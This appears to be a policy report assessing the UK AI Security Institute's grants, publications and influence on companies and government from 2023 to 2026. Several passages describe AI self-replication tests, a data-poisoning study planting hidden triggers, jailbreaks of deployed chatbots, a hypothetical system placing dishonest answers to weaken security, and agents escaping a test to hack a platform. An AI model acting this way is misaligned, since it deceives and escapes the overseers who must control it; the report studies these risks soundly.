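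Many of the winners came from outside AI safety. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and incentives affect behaviour, and will apply this economic theory to AI systems. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and forget, which designers of human institutions can't choose for people. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

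The partnership creates two conflicts of interest, because the Institute tests models from both OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic, which is also a backer. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* gives a reasonable motive, that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that some ideas are better pursued outside the leading companies. The money pays for outside research, not the Institute's tests, but the Institute already relies on these companies for access to their models, and a large donation gives it another reason not to offend them.

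The other conflict involves Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the project's advisory board and founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. LawZero is developing an AI system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them. Bengio is among the most respected researchers in the field, and the advisers may have had no say in individual awards. Even so, a public funder should routinely explain how it handles such connections, and the Institute did not do so in its announcement.

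Short project lengths may also have limited what the fund could achieve. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects the Institute funded directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general. One applicant pointed out that starting within two weeks of a decision left no time to recruit a researcher. Six months is long enough for existing staff to run an experiment, but rarely long enough to find a difficult proof.

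### Why a small team would pay others

In 2025 the AI Security Institute's alignment team said it would use safety case sketches to divide alignment into smaller problems, then fund specialists to work on them in parallel. The team thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as the field had.

Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, illustrated the plan with *debate*, the method for which Irving is best known. Researchers train an AI system by having it argue about the answer to a question, in a game designed so that honest answers win. To trust the trained system, a developer would need evidence on several points, which call for different kinds of expert:

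- **The rules of the game.** Honesty has to be the best strategy. In some versions, a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would take impossibly long to refute it. This is a problem for complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are to solve.
- **The training.** The system has to have learned the best strategy, and not have avoided trying some options. This involves learning theory, the mathematics of how systems learn from examples.
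- **The human judges.** People make systematic mistakes, and a debater could exploit them. Cognitive scientists know most about these.
- **The remaining errors.** Even a successful method will probably fail occasionally, and the failures may not be random.

If a system answers honestly 99.9% of the time and a company asks it 100,000 questions, it will give about 100 dishonest answers. If these are scattered at random, most will probably do little damage. But a system that could choose where to be dishonest might use all 100 to weaken the company's security.

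The Institute could not hire leading specialists in all these fields, and few professors would give up a university post for a two-year government contract. A grant can pay for part of their time. Grants also bring new people into AI safety, which increases the supply of researchers, whereas hiring from OpenAI or Redwood Research only moves existing researchers between employers.

The AI Security Institute risks steering everybody else's work toward its own theories. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* admits that many of its suggested alignment questions are about debate and similar methods, because the Institute's staff and collaborators had worked on those most. The team also invited other proposals and deliberately chose topics that it thought AI safety researchers underrated. Somewhat reassuringly, one commenter on the team's 2025 post did not expect debate to work but still thought the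 smaller problems would be broadly useful.

### The case against becoming a research funder

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the Institute should concentrate on what only it can do and should not, for example, become a research funder. They worry that this would overstretch its technical staff, who are its most valuable asset. The UK already has UKRI and ARIA to fund research, but only one government team with early access to frontier models.

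Funding outside research can take up a lot of time that a small team could spend on its own research. For the Alignment Project, researchers had to assess over 800 applications and help 101 applicants rewrite theirs. The Institute also offered each winner an expert to consult throughout the project. If this advice took half a day a month for each of 60 projects, it would take 30 days a month, or the full-time work of one and a half researchers.

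It also makes the programme vulnerable when people leave. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer. By August the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* website said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the Institute expected to offer other academic grants. The website gave no reason. The departures to Resolution, announced in June, are probably part of the explanation, because the Institute lost people who had defined the problems and could judge the answers.

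Cavanaugh and Camilleri are right about the administration but less convincing about the choice of projects. A general research funder would struggle to tell which complexity theory proofs matter for AI safety, but the Institute's specialists can because they work on the problem themselves. The systemic safety grants are a sensible compromise, since other public bodies handled most of the assessment and the Institute made the final decision.

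A new team should keep a project in-house if the project requires an unreleased model or secret material, or if the team needs an answer within weeks. It can fund outsiders when the results can be public, the answer can wait a year, and the best people would never join the civil service. Before it awards the first grant, it should decide who will supervise the projects if its lead researcher leaves.

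## How the research output changed from 2023 to 2025

The Institute's own staff also published more while it was funding outside researchers. About half of its blog posts in 2024 were news, plans and general reports. In 2025 nearly three-quarters were research, and for the first time several were mainly about remedies.

### Counting the posts

UK AISI's blog index lists 23 posts for 2024 and 33 for 2025. Going by their titles and summaries, they divide as follows.

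| Kind of post | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and experiments on models | 3 | 4 |
| Methods for testing a system or arguing that it is safe | 4 | 9 |
| Software tools | 2 | 2 |
| Remedies | 0 | 6 |
| Studies of people and interviews with experts | 2 | 3 |
| News, plans, grants and general reports | 12 | 9 |
| **Total** | **23** | **33** |

Research posts rose from 11 to 24, and methods and remedies account for 11 of the 13 extra. Some of the sorting is debatable. Six posts that outline an approach, such as the February 2024 account of how the Institute evaluates models, count as plans in the table. If they counted as research, research posts would still have risen, from 13 to 28.

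The Institute's labels make the change look sharper. Seven of the 2025 posts are labelled "Red Team" and four "Control", while no 2024 post has either label. But the Institute was already attacking models' safeguards in April 2024, and Redwood Research's experiment for the Bletchley summit was about controlling an untrusted model. The Institute may also have added or renamed labels later. The web address of its page of Red Team posts still contains the word "safeguards", which suggests that the team's name is newer than some of its work.

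The blog begins in February 2024, so there is no count for 2023. The number of posts is a crude measure of output, because a conference invitation counts as much as a study that took a year. The count also leaves out anything the Institute sent only to ministers, security agencies or developers.

The Institute's research page provides a second measure. In February 2025 it had 18 entries, 16 of them from 2024. All 18 were also on the blog, and they included a call for conference submissions and a bounty for new tests. The page's later version lists publications from at least 29 dates in 2025. Staff also took ten papers to that year's NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, according to AISI (2025). Research output therefore grew, probably by more than the blog suggests.

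Counting papers can still overstate the Institute's contribution, because much of the work was collaborative. A well-known 2025 paper on corrupted training data had 13 authors, four of them Institute staff, and a large study of persuasion had ten, five of them Institute staff.

### From demonstrations to papers

In 2023 the Taskforce produced demonstrations and progress reports. Partner organisations did much of the research behind the demonstrations, and the Institute published its account of the methods only in February 2024. The work was a reasonable use of a small team's time before a summit, but it gave other researchers little to check or build on.

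In 2024, the Institute mostly produced what a new testing body needs. It published results from its April exercise and its two joint tests with the United States, explained how it wrote its tests, and released Inspect.

It also ran the secretariat for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an evidence review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Experts from 30 countries, the UN and the EU contributed, and the interim version came out that May. Ilott and Leung wanted the report to give governments a shared baseline, so that they could agree in advance which harms to worry about and how to detect them. A government team was well placed to do this work, since other governments had to nominate experts and accept the process. But the work was coordination rather than new research, and Bengio's drafting team was responsible for the conclusions.

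By 2025 the typical output was a paper on a general question. Several were about how to measure AI systems properly, others about how to test safeguards, and others about how chatbots influence people. The Institute also published research on how to limit and monitor AI agents that their users can't fully trust. In December it released its Frontier AI Trends Report.

Four of the 2025 projects show the range of this work. They also differ in how much they needed a government team.

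### Can a model copy itself?

In spring 2025 the Institute released RepliBench, a set of tests for *self-replication*, an AI system's ability to copy itself onto other computers without human help. This matters because a developer can switch off a model on its own machines but might not be able to find every copy elsewhere. To replicate, a model would have to obtain computing power, get its own weights and set up a working copy.

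The Institute tests simplified versions of self-replication tasks separately, since a full test would require letting a model try to escape. According to its Trends Report, models' success rate on these tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The Institute found no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

The increase since 2023 is more informative than the 60% figure itself, which is not the chance that a model could escape. If an escape needed four steps and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each one, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Real computer systems also have defences that a simplified task may leave out. However, a model that could retry a failed step would do better than 13%, and the Institute acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

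Being in government helped the Institute compare models from different developers. Each company can test its own unreleased models but can't normally test its rivals', whereas the Institute had tested models from several developers, some before release. It could also ask national security colleagues which details would help an attacker. It does not publish the details of its high-risk tasks, so outsiders have to accept its judgement of how realistic those tasks are.

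### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of the four projects examined whether AI can change people's political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments with 76,977 participants in total. *Science* published the study in December, and Beaumont described it as the Institute's first paper in the journal.

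The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and worked as follows:

1. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The statements covered 707 issues.
2. Participants in the main groups talked with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to win them over. They had to exchange at least two messages and could exchange up to ten. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.
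3. Everyone rated the statement again. The researchers compared the ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

They also varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. These were the main effects, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in the model's original training | 1.59 |
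| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

The weak effect of personal information was surprising because many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. Later training had a much larger effect. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose among draft replies. This method made a small model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A propagandist might therefore not need a leading company's best model.

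Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Of the 466,769 checkable claims they made, 81% were rated accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive in one experiment. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model which makes many claims may run out of reliable ones.

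A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion. This persistence is better evidence of real influence than a rating taken straight after the conversation.

The main limitation is that the participants were paid. Many voters would not spend nine minutes arguing about tax policy with a chatbot, so the results show how well AI can persuade people who engage with it, not how much it would change an election. The participant total combines three experiments, so it may count some people more than once. A language model did most of the fact-checking, although its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers in a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

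The researchers could probably have run this study outside government. They used models that were publicly available or sold to customers, and half of them had no post at the Institute. The Institute most likely contributed money, engineers and a reason to ask the question. It was also freer than a company to report that a popular product had become more persuasive and less accurate between two versions.

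### How many documents it takes to corrupt a model

Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In a *data-poisoning* attack, someone plants documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour. The model acts normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, so ordinary tests may never reveal the behaviour.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. Such a requirement would protect the largest models, because they train on the most text. The team came from the Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

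The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random word fragments. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt.

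The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That is 0.00016% of the about 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. Some earlier researchers had assumed a poisoned share of 0.1%, which for models of that size would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents. One person could write 250 documents, but planting 155,000 would be a large operation.

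Other experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that the trigger made it comply. The number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

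The study does not show that anyone could corrupt a commercial chatbot this way. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the hidden behaviour would survive the full safety training that companies apply before release, and further training on clean text weakened it in one experiment. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more useful attack, such as making an agent leak a company's files, might need many more examples. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a modern model.

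The Institute's position in government helped bring a company and a national institute together, and publicly funded supercomputers, including Isambard-AI, supplied some of the computing. But Anthropic's contribution was at least as important. Javier Rando of Anthropic designed and ran the experiments on the 72 models, with advice from two colleagues there. Alexandra Souly of the Institute ran most of the other experiments. This was useful joint research on a problem that all developers share, but it was not an outside check on Anthropic.

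### Better statistics for AI tests

Two further papers, both written entirely by Institute staff, dealt with weaknesses in how evaluators analyse their results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for analysing results that come in groups, such as several attempts at each question and several questions on each subject.

Suppose a model attempts ten questions ten times each. It gets the same six right every time and fails the other four, so it scores 60%.

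- An analyst who treats all 100 attempts as separate evidence gets a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points.
- But repeating a question that always gives the same result adds no information about how the model would do on new questions. With only ten useful results, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10), or about 15 points.

The first analyst would be far too confident that this model was better than one that scored 50%. HiBayES estimates how much results vary between attempts, questions and subjects, and includes all of this variation in the final uncertainty. This is most useful for agent tests, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars, so evaluators can't afford many.

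*HiBayES* doesn't always improve much on simpler methods. AISI's post about it describes three trials on public tests. When the researchers used it to compare two models, they found differences similar to those from a standard statistical test, though they could describe the uncertainty more fully.

The other paper, *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), addresses automatic marking, which had already misled the Institute in its tests of long laboratory instructions. It shows how to measure whether a marking model is biased while also using it to evaluate other models. The usual measures of agreement show how often a model and a person give different marks, but not whether the model is erratic or consistently harsh.

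Their method assumes that each answer has a hidden score, which cut-off points divide into marks from 1 to 10. In the simplest version:

*hidden score = a + b × g*

Here *a* is the average score, and *g* is +1 if a model marked the answer and −1 if a person did, so the gap between the two markers is 2*b*. Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is −0.5 and the cut-off between marks of 5 and 6 is at 0. The chance of a mark of 6 or more is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−hidden score)), which is about 62% for a person and 38% for the model. The model is much stricter, so an evaluator who relied on it would underestimate the system being tested.

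Researchers can add terms to test for other biases, such as whether a marking model gives higher marks to its own answers or to long ones. The method also gives a range for each bias, so a team can avoid rewriting its marking instructions because of a chance difference.

All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show how the method works, not how biased real marking models are. The method can reduce the cost of expert marking but can't remove it, because people still need to mark a sample of answers to compare with the model's marks.

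Neither paper required secret material or an unreleased model. A university statistics department could have written them, but the Institute had a practical reason to do so because it runs so many tests. It also released the methods as free software, which a new team could use from the start to avoid some of the mistakes in the early tests.

### What the Institute publishes and what it keeps back

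The Institute's openness depends on the subject. For the persuasion study, the researchers registered their plans in advance, named every model, and published their code and materials. For the data-poisoning study, they published the findings but not the code or data. For self-replication, the Institute published a trend and a general description of the tasks.

Souly and colleagues published because the attacks were already in the scientific literature and because they expected publicity to help defenders more than attackers. An attacker has to plant the documents first, while a developer can inspect the data and the finished model afterwards. This is a sensible argument, and a new team could apply the same test to its own publications.

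The decisions about whether to release code are harder to reconcile. Hackenburg and colleagues released their code even though they warned that people with little computing power could use their training method to build highly persuasive models. Souly and colleagues withheld their code, although their attack was less complete. Differences in the co-authors and the norms of their fields may explain these decisions better than the level of risk does.

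The Institute was more cautious about publishing results for individual models. It had tested 16 models by November 2024 but had published detailed results for only seven by the end of that year, including the five it did not name. Ilott and Leung explained that results often contain sensitive material. The 2025 Trends Report drew on many more models but combined their results, and the Institute said it did not intend to compare particular models or developers.

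This keeps dangerous details secret and protects the Institute's relationships with companies. It also meant that someone choosing between two chatbots, or an MP asking which company has the weakest safeguards, learned little from the Institute's work in 2025. One exception came that November, when the Institute described its alignment tests of three named Claude models, one of which it tested before release.

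### Why the output changed

The simplest explanation for the larger number of papers is that the Institute had more researchers. The technical team had grown to over 30 researchers by May 2024, and many of those who joined that year would not have finished a major project until 2025. The persuasion study appeared in *Science* a year after its first participant took part. Much of the 2025 output therefore resulted from hiring and decisions made in 2024. This explains the increase well, but not why so many of the papers were about remedies.

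Ministers and managers had also announced new priorities. The Institute took its present name in February 2025, in March it promised more work on safety measures, and in May it published its research agenda. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* noted that the agenda put more emphasis on technical solutions. Five of the year's six posts on remedies were published after the agenda, as would be expected if the new priorities influenced the research.

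However, some of the new work began before the announcements. The persuasion experiments started in December 2024, and the Institute published its principles for testing safeguards ten days before it changed its name. It published a paper on controlling agents a month after it said it would do more on remedies, and few teams could plan and write such a paper that quickly. The announcements probably confirmed and expanded a change that researchers had already started.

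More capable models gave researchers new things to study. According to the Trends Report, the best models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. Measuring whether an agent can copy itself is of little use if it can't finish an hour's work. Safeguards had also become harder to break, which made red-teaming a research problem in its own right. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times more effort to get round one model's safeguards than those of another released six months earlier.

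But better models can't explain everything. The data-poisoning study used fairly small ones, and the statistical methods would have been useful in 2023.

The evidence that the Institute began to publish more freely is weak. Posts with test results rose only from three to four, when they should have increased sharply if it had become more willing to reveal its findings. The growth was in work on methods and remedies, which is usually safer to publish and less likely to embarrass a company. Staff may have chosen these subjects partly for that reason, since researchers want publications that future employers can read.

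New staff and the time research takes probably explain most of the increase in volume. More capable models and the new priorities better explain the choice of subjects. A minister who funds a similar team should therefore expect mainly test reports and tools in the first full year, and substantial papers in the second.

### Whether 2026 continued the trend

The number of posts kept rising, reaching 41 by the end of October 2026, but the mix moved back towards test results. At least ten posts reported tests of models, up from four in 2025, and seven of these measured cyber skills. No post had the label "Control", probably because the Red Team had taken over much of that work. The Institute also continued to study how AI affects people, including whether chatbots admit to being AI when asked.

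Publication also became more open in 2026. The Institute published separate results for named models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, whereas the Trends Report had mostly avoided such comparisons. It was also frank about its own failure that July. In *control ownership perspective*, Ciaran Martin called its account of the incident "accessible and candid" and praised its specific lessons. Martin once ran the National Cyber Security Centre, so he is not a complete outsider, but he knows how rarely government bodies describe their security failures in such detail.

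## Judging whether the research capacity works

The growing number of papers and test reports shows that the Institute's staff were productive, but not whether their work made anyone safer. To judge a team like this, a government can look first at its inputs, mainly people and money, and its outputs, such as tests, papers and software. It can then look for changes AI companies made because of the team's work, and for decisions ministers would otherwise have made differently.

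Official reports include many inputs and outputs because these are easy to count. The effects on companies and ministers matter most, but they are harder to prove because nobody knows for certain what either would have done without the team. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that the Institute's role was to build evidence "to inform government decision making", according to Parallel Parliament. By that standard, the most important test is its influence on government.

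### What DSIT counted

DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026 shows how much easier the first two kinds of evidence are to collect. In it, the Permanent Secretary credited the Institute with testing over 30 advanced models, publishing the Trends Report, securing access agreements with the major developers and growing to over 100 technical staff. The staff and agreements are inputs, while the tests and the Trends Report are outputs. The Permanent Secretary also praised Inspect as an international reference point, which is slightly better evidence because other testers chose to use the software.

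DSIT did have indicators for its wider goals, but the relevant one was no use for judging the Institute. DSIT placed the Institute under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator was the share of UK adults who had recently experienced potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That share fell from 68% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. The survey behind this figure covers about 50 kinds of harm, and the quality of the Institute's work could have varied widely without affecting the result.

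The annual report also lists £240 million for the Institute, as part of a research budget for the four years from 2026–27. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million a year that the AI Security Institute reports. The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 came later. The New York Times put the 2026 budget of the Institute's American counterpart at about $10 million. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much. A government that plans to spend much less should not expect the same results, but a large budget does not show that a team is good, and neither did the Taskforce's old measure, total years of experience.

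Large output figures can mislead too. In his review of 2025, Beaumont reported that a red-teaming exercise with the AI security company Grey Swan had identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. The figure probably includes many successful attacks that used similar weaknesses, and a single fault in the safeguards against biological weapons could matter more than thousands of such attacks.

### What changed at the AI companies

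The Institute has a working process for getting companies to fix faults. In spring 2026 its red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". His description is believable, but it doesn't show how often the fixes work.

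The best-documented cases come from 2025, when the Institute tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse. Beaumont reported that the tests revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Some were new *universal jailbreaks*, methods that make a model answer many kinds of harmful question.

Both companies published their own accounts that September. OpenAI said that the Institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some of these led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and more training for the software that detects harmful requests. Anthropic described a universal jailbreak that had evaded its usual detection methods. It said it had restructured its safeguards because patching that one jailbreak would have left similar weaknesses in place.

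These accounts are good evidence because each company admitted a weakness and described what it changed. But they are not neutral, since companies benefit from being seen to cooperate with a government. Anthropic also credited the British and American institutes together, so its account does not show how much the UK team found on its own.

Ministers usually give only totals. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the Institute had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities in AI models, according to Parallel Parliament. A number of faults found is much less useful than a record of what happened to them. Suppose testers report 20 serious faults in a year:

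- Developers fix 15 of them, nine before the model's release.
- The testers try again three months later and get round three of the repairs.
- The other 12 repairs hold, so the lasting success rate is 12 ÷ 20 = 60%.

The Institute could publish figures like these for all developers combined without revealing any attack methods. Readers would then know how often companies act on its findings and how often they do so in time.

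General improvements in safeguards, such as those in the Trends Report, are weaker evidence of the Institute's influence, because developers have their own safety teams and would have improved their safeguards anyway. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that developers use the Institute's findings to strengthen their protections, but it doesn't separate the Institute's contribution from the developers' own.

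The Institute's influence on earlier stages of development is less clear. The Institute says it has privileged access to companies' development methods and can support their decisions about safety. But The New York Times reported that the Institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their general approach but keep the details secret. The published cases all concern safeguards, which developers can change late in the process. No company in these cases delayed or cancelled a release because of what the Institute found.

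### What changed in government

In April 2026, ministers cited the Institute's finding on Mythos in their letter to business leaders while the finding was still new. This is a simple example of influence on government, but it does not show how many businesses improved their defences.

The effects of the Institute's work with the security agencies are harder to judge. Beaumont reported that in 2025 the Institute ran several exercises and briefings with national security partners and other parts of government to help officials plan for new AI abilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. These are outputs, and Beaumont did not report whether they led to a better emergency plan or a faster response when officials faced a similar problem again.

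There are good reasons to keep such details from the public, but members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material. The committee could ask what officials changed after each exercise, then publish a short judgement without the details.

The Institute has also influenced other governments. Leung met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. Olivia Shen, an Australian policy researcher who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that the Institute had become a template for others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries. Governments evidently found the idea attractive, though several copied it before there was much evidence that it worked.

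### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 the Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks. The next day he read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. The transcript is in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

In the letter, the directors advised Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that evidence suggested this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, but that it might lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They warned that current safety techniques had "significant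 limitations", and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham used this warning to argue that humans must always keep control of AI. In his statement of 30 November he called for international agreement on four "guardrails":

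- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Institute would offer its expertise to other countries and publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

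Burnham sounded more certain than the Institute. He told MPs that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and his office described a "dangerous tipping point". The Straits Times attributed the words about recent months to the directors' letter, but the transcript shows that Burnham added them after he finished quoting it. He also read out the directors' statement that they were highly uncertain, and his office published the letter that afternoon, so anyone could compare it with his speech. Other governments should also publish the scientific advice their ministers quote, because caveats can easily get lost in a political speech.

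The letter was only one influence on the Prime Minister. It arrived the day before he spoke, but he had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. On 28 November he discussed the risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He also cited AI-assisted attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre, which had received more such reports in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham credited both the Institute and his conversations with the companies and other leaders. The Institute had probably given him much of the same advice before it wrote the letter.

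The Institute's particular contribution was a technical judgement from people who do not sell AI. This helped the Prime Minister, who was hearing similar warnings from company executives and could ask his own staff whether to believe them. Burnham called the Institute a "global asset" and credited Rishi Sunak, a political opponent, with creating it.

The advice affected diplomacy and ministers' attention to AI more than the law. Six days after the statement, the Business Secretary rejected compulsory testing. Burnham gave the Institute a larger role because of its warning. There is no sign that the directors exaggerated the danger, but any team that gains work by finding risks should have outsiders check its judgement.

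### What outside reviewers have examined

Parliament has done the most useful checking so far. On 13 October 2026 a Commons committee heard from former AI company researchers and from Irving. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed, and then the Institute's director, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the MPs' questions to the companies, which included how they worked with the Institute. Such hearings are a good way to test claims of influence, because MPs can ask the companies and the Institute about the same fault on the same afternoon.

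In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the Institute's work "invaluable" and recommended that the government protect the Institute's access to models and its ability to attract talent. But the ten gaps the committee listed were in the UK's laws and rules for AI. It was mainly reviewing what powers the country needed, not how well the Institute had used its money.

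In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In September another MP, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask how confident the government was that developers were testing their models thoroughly before release (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her question would make a good test of the Institute's usefulness, because a minister with a successful testing team should be able to answer it for each major developer, at least in private.

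The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, has reviewed the department as a whole. Its *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) found that DSIT spent £735.5 million less than its estimate that year. That is about 11 times the Institute's annual funding, so a review on that scale would be unlikely to reveal it if the Institute wasted its entire budget. A separate study could examine what a typical evaluation costs and whether anyone in government used the results.

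Cavanaugh and Camilleri, two outside policy analysts, called the Institute "highly effective" because it had found vulnerabilities, produced tools that others adopted and brought technical talent into government. But their evidence came from the government. They cited DSIT's annual report for the first point, the Institute's blog for the second and the Civil Service Commission for the third.

They also credit the AI testing and assurance businesses that grew up around the Institute and the Bletchley summit with 12,500 jobs and over £1 billion a year for the economy. These figures are a poor measure of the Institute's success because some of the businesses, such as Faculty, are older than the Institute, and demand for AI testing would have grown without it.

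### Four reasons for doubt

Most of the evidence of the Institute's effects comes from the Institute, ministers or the companies it tests, all of whom benefit if their cooperation looks successful. Some support comes from outsiders, as a journalist watched the red team break a model's safeguards and specialist testers adopted Inspect. This is enough to believe that the Institute's staff are competent and that the faults they find are real, but judging how much safer the models became would require the repair figures described earlier.

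Testing may also make companies look safer than they are, because some customers will assume that a model passed if a government institute examined it. But the Institute refuses to certify models, and it now publishes some results for named models, which give customers better information than a company's summary.

That protection depends on testers being able to publish what they find. During the November hearing, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The Institute could reduce this risk by stating in each report whether the developer asked for anything to be removed and, in general terms, why.

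Critics also ask what knowledge can achieve without legal power. It has led companies to change their safeguards and ministers to warn businesses without a new law, but these were fairly easy decisions. In November, the MPs raised a harder case, in which the Institute considers a model dangerous and the developer disagrees. The Institute's record in easier cases is weak evidence of what would happen in that one.

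Other evaluators might be able to do the Institute's work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn of growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. METR and academic researchers also find serious faults, and METR tested Mythos 5.1 when the Institute could not. The Institute's advantages are its links to the security agencies and its direct access to ministers. It was also the only government body outside the United States to receive the original Mythos for safety testing.

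These advantages justify a government team for secret work and urgent advice, but not for repeating every test that a non-profit can run. A second test is still useful when the first result is surprising. The Institute could show its value by comparing its findings with those of other testers on the same model. If it regularly found serious problems that they missed, or explained to ministers what those problems meant for the UK, it would be worth the extra cost.

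### A checklist for judging a government AI research team

| Question | The UK's result | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can the team attract and keep experts? | Over 100 technical staff by June 2026, but several research leaders left | The share of technical staff who leave each year |
| Does it have stable funding? | Yes, £240 million over four years and a later increase | What it spends, and what an evaluation costs |
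| Do other specialists use its work? | Yes, especially Inspect | Independent reviews of its private tests |
| Do developers fix the faults it finds? | Yes, in several documented cases | The share they fix, how quickly, and whether the repairs last |
| Does it affect decisions to release a model? | Not shown | Cases in which a developer delayed or changed a launch because of its findings |
| Do ministers act on its advice? | Yes on public warnings and diplomacy, but not on compulsory testing | What officials changed after national security exercises |
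| Does it find things that other testers miss? | Probably, because of its access to secret knowledge | A comparison of different testers' findings on the same model |
| Does it control the risks of its own tests? | It failed to in July 2026 and has since tightened its controls | An independent test of the new controls |
| Does anyone outside check its performance? | Partly, through MPs and journalists | A value-for-money study of the Institute itself |
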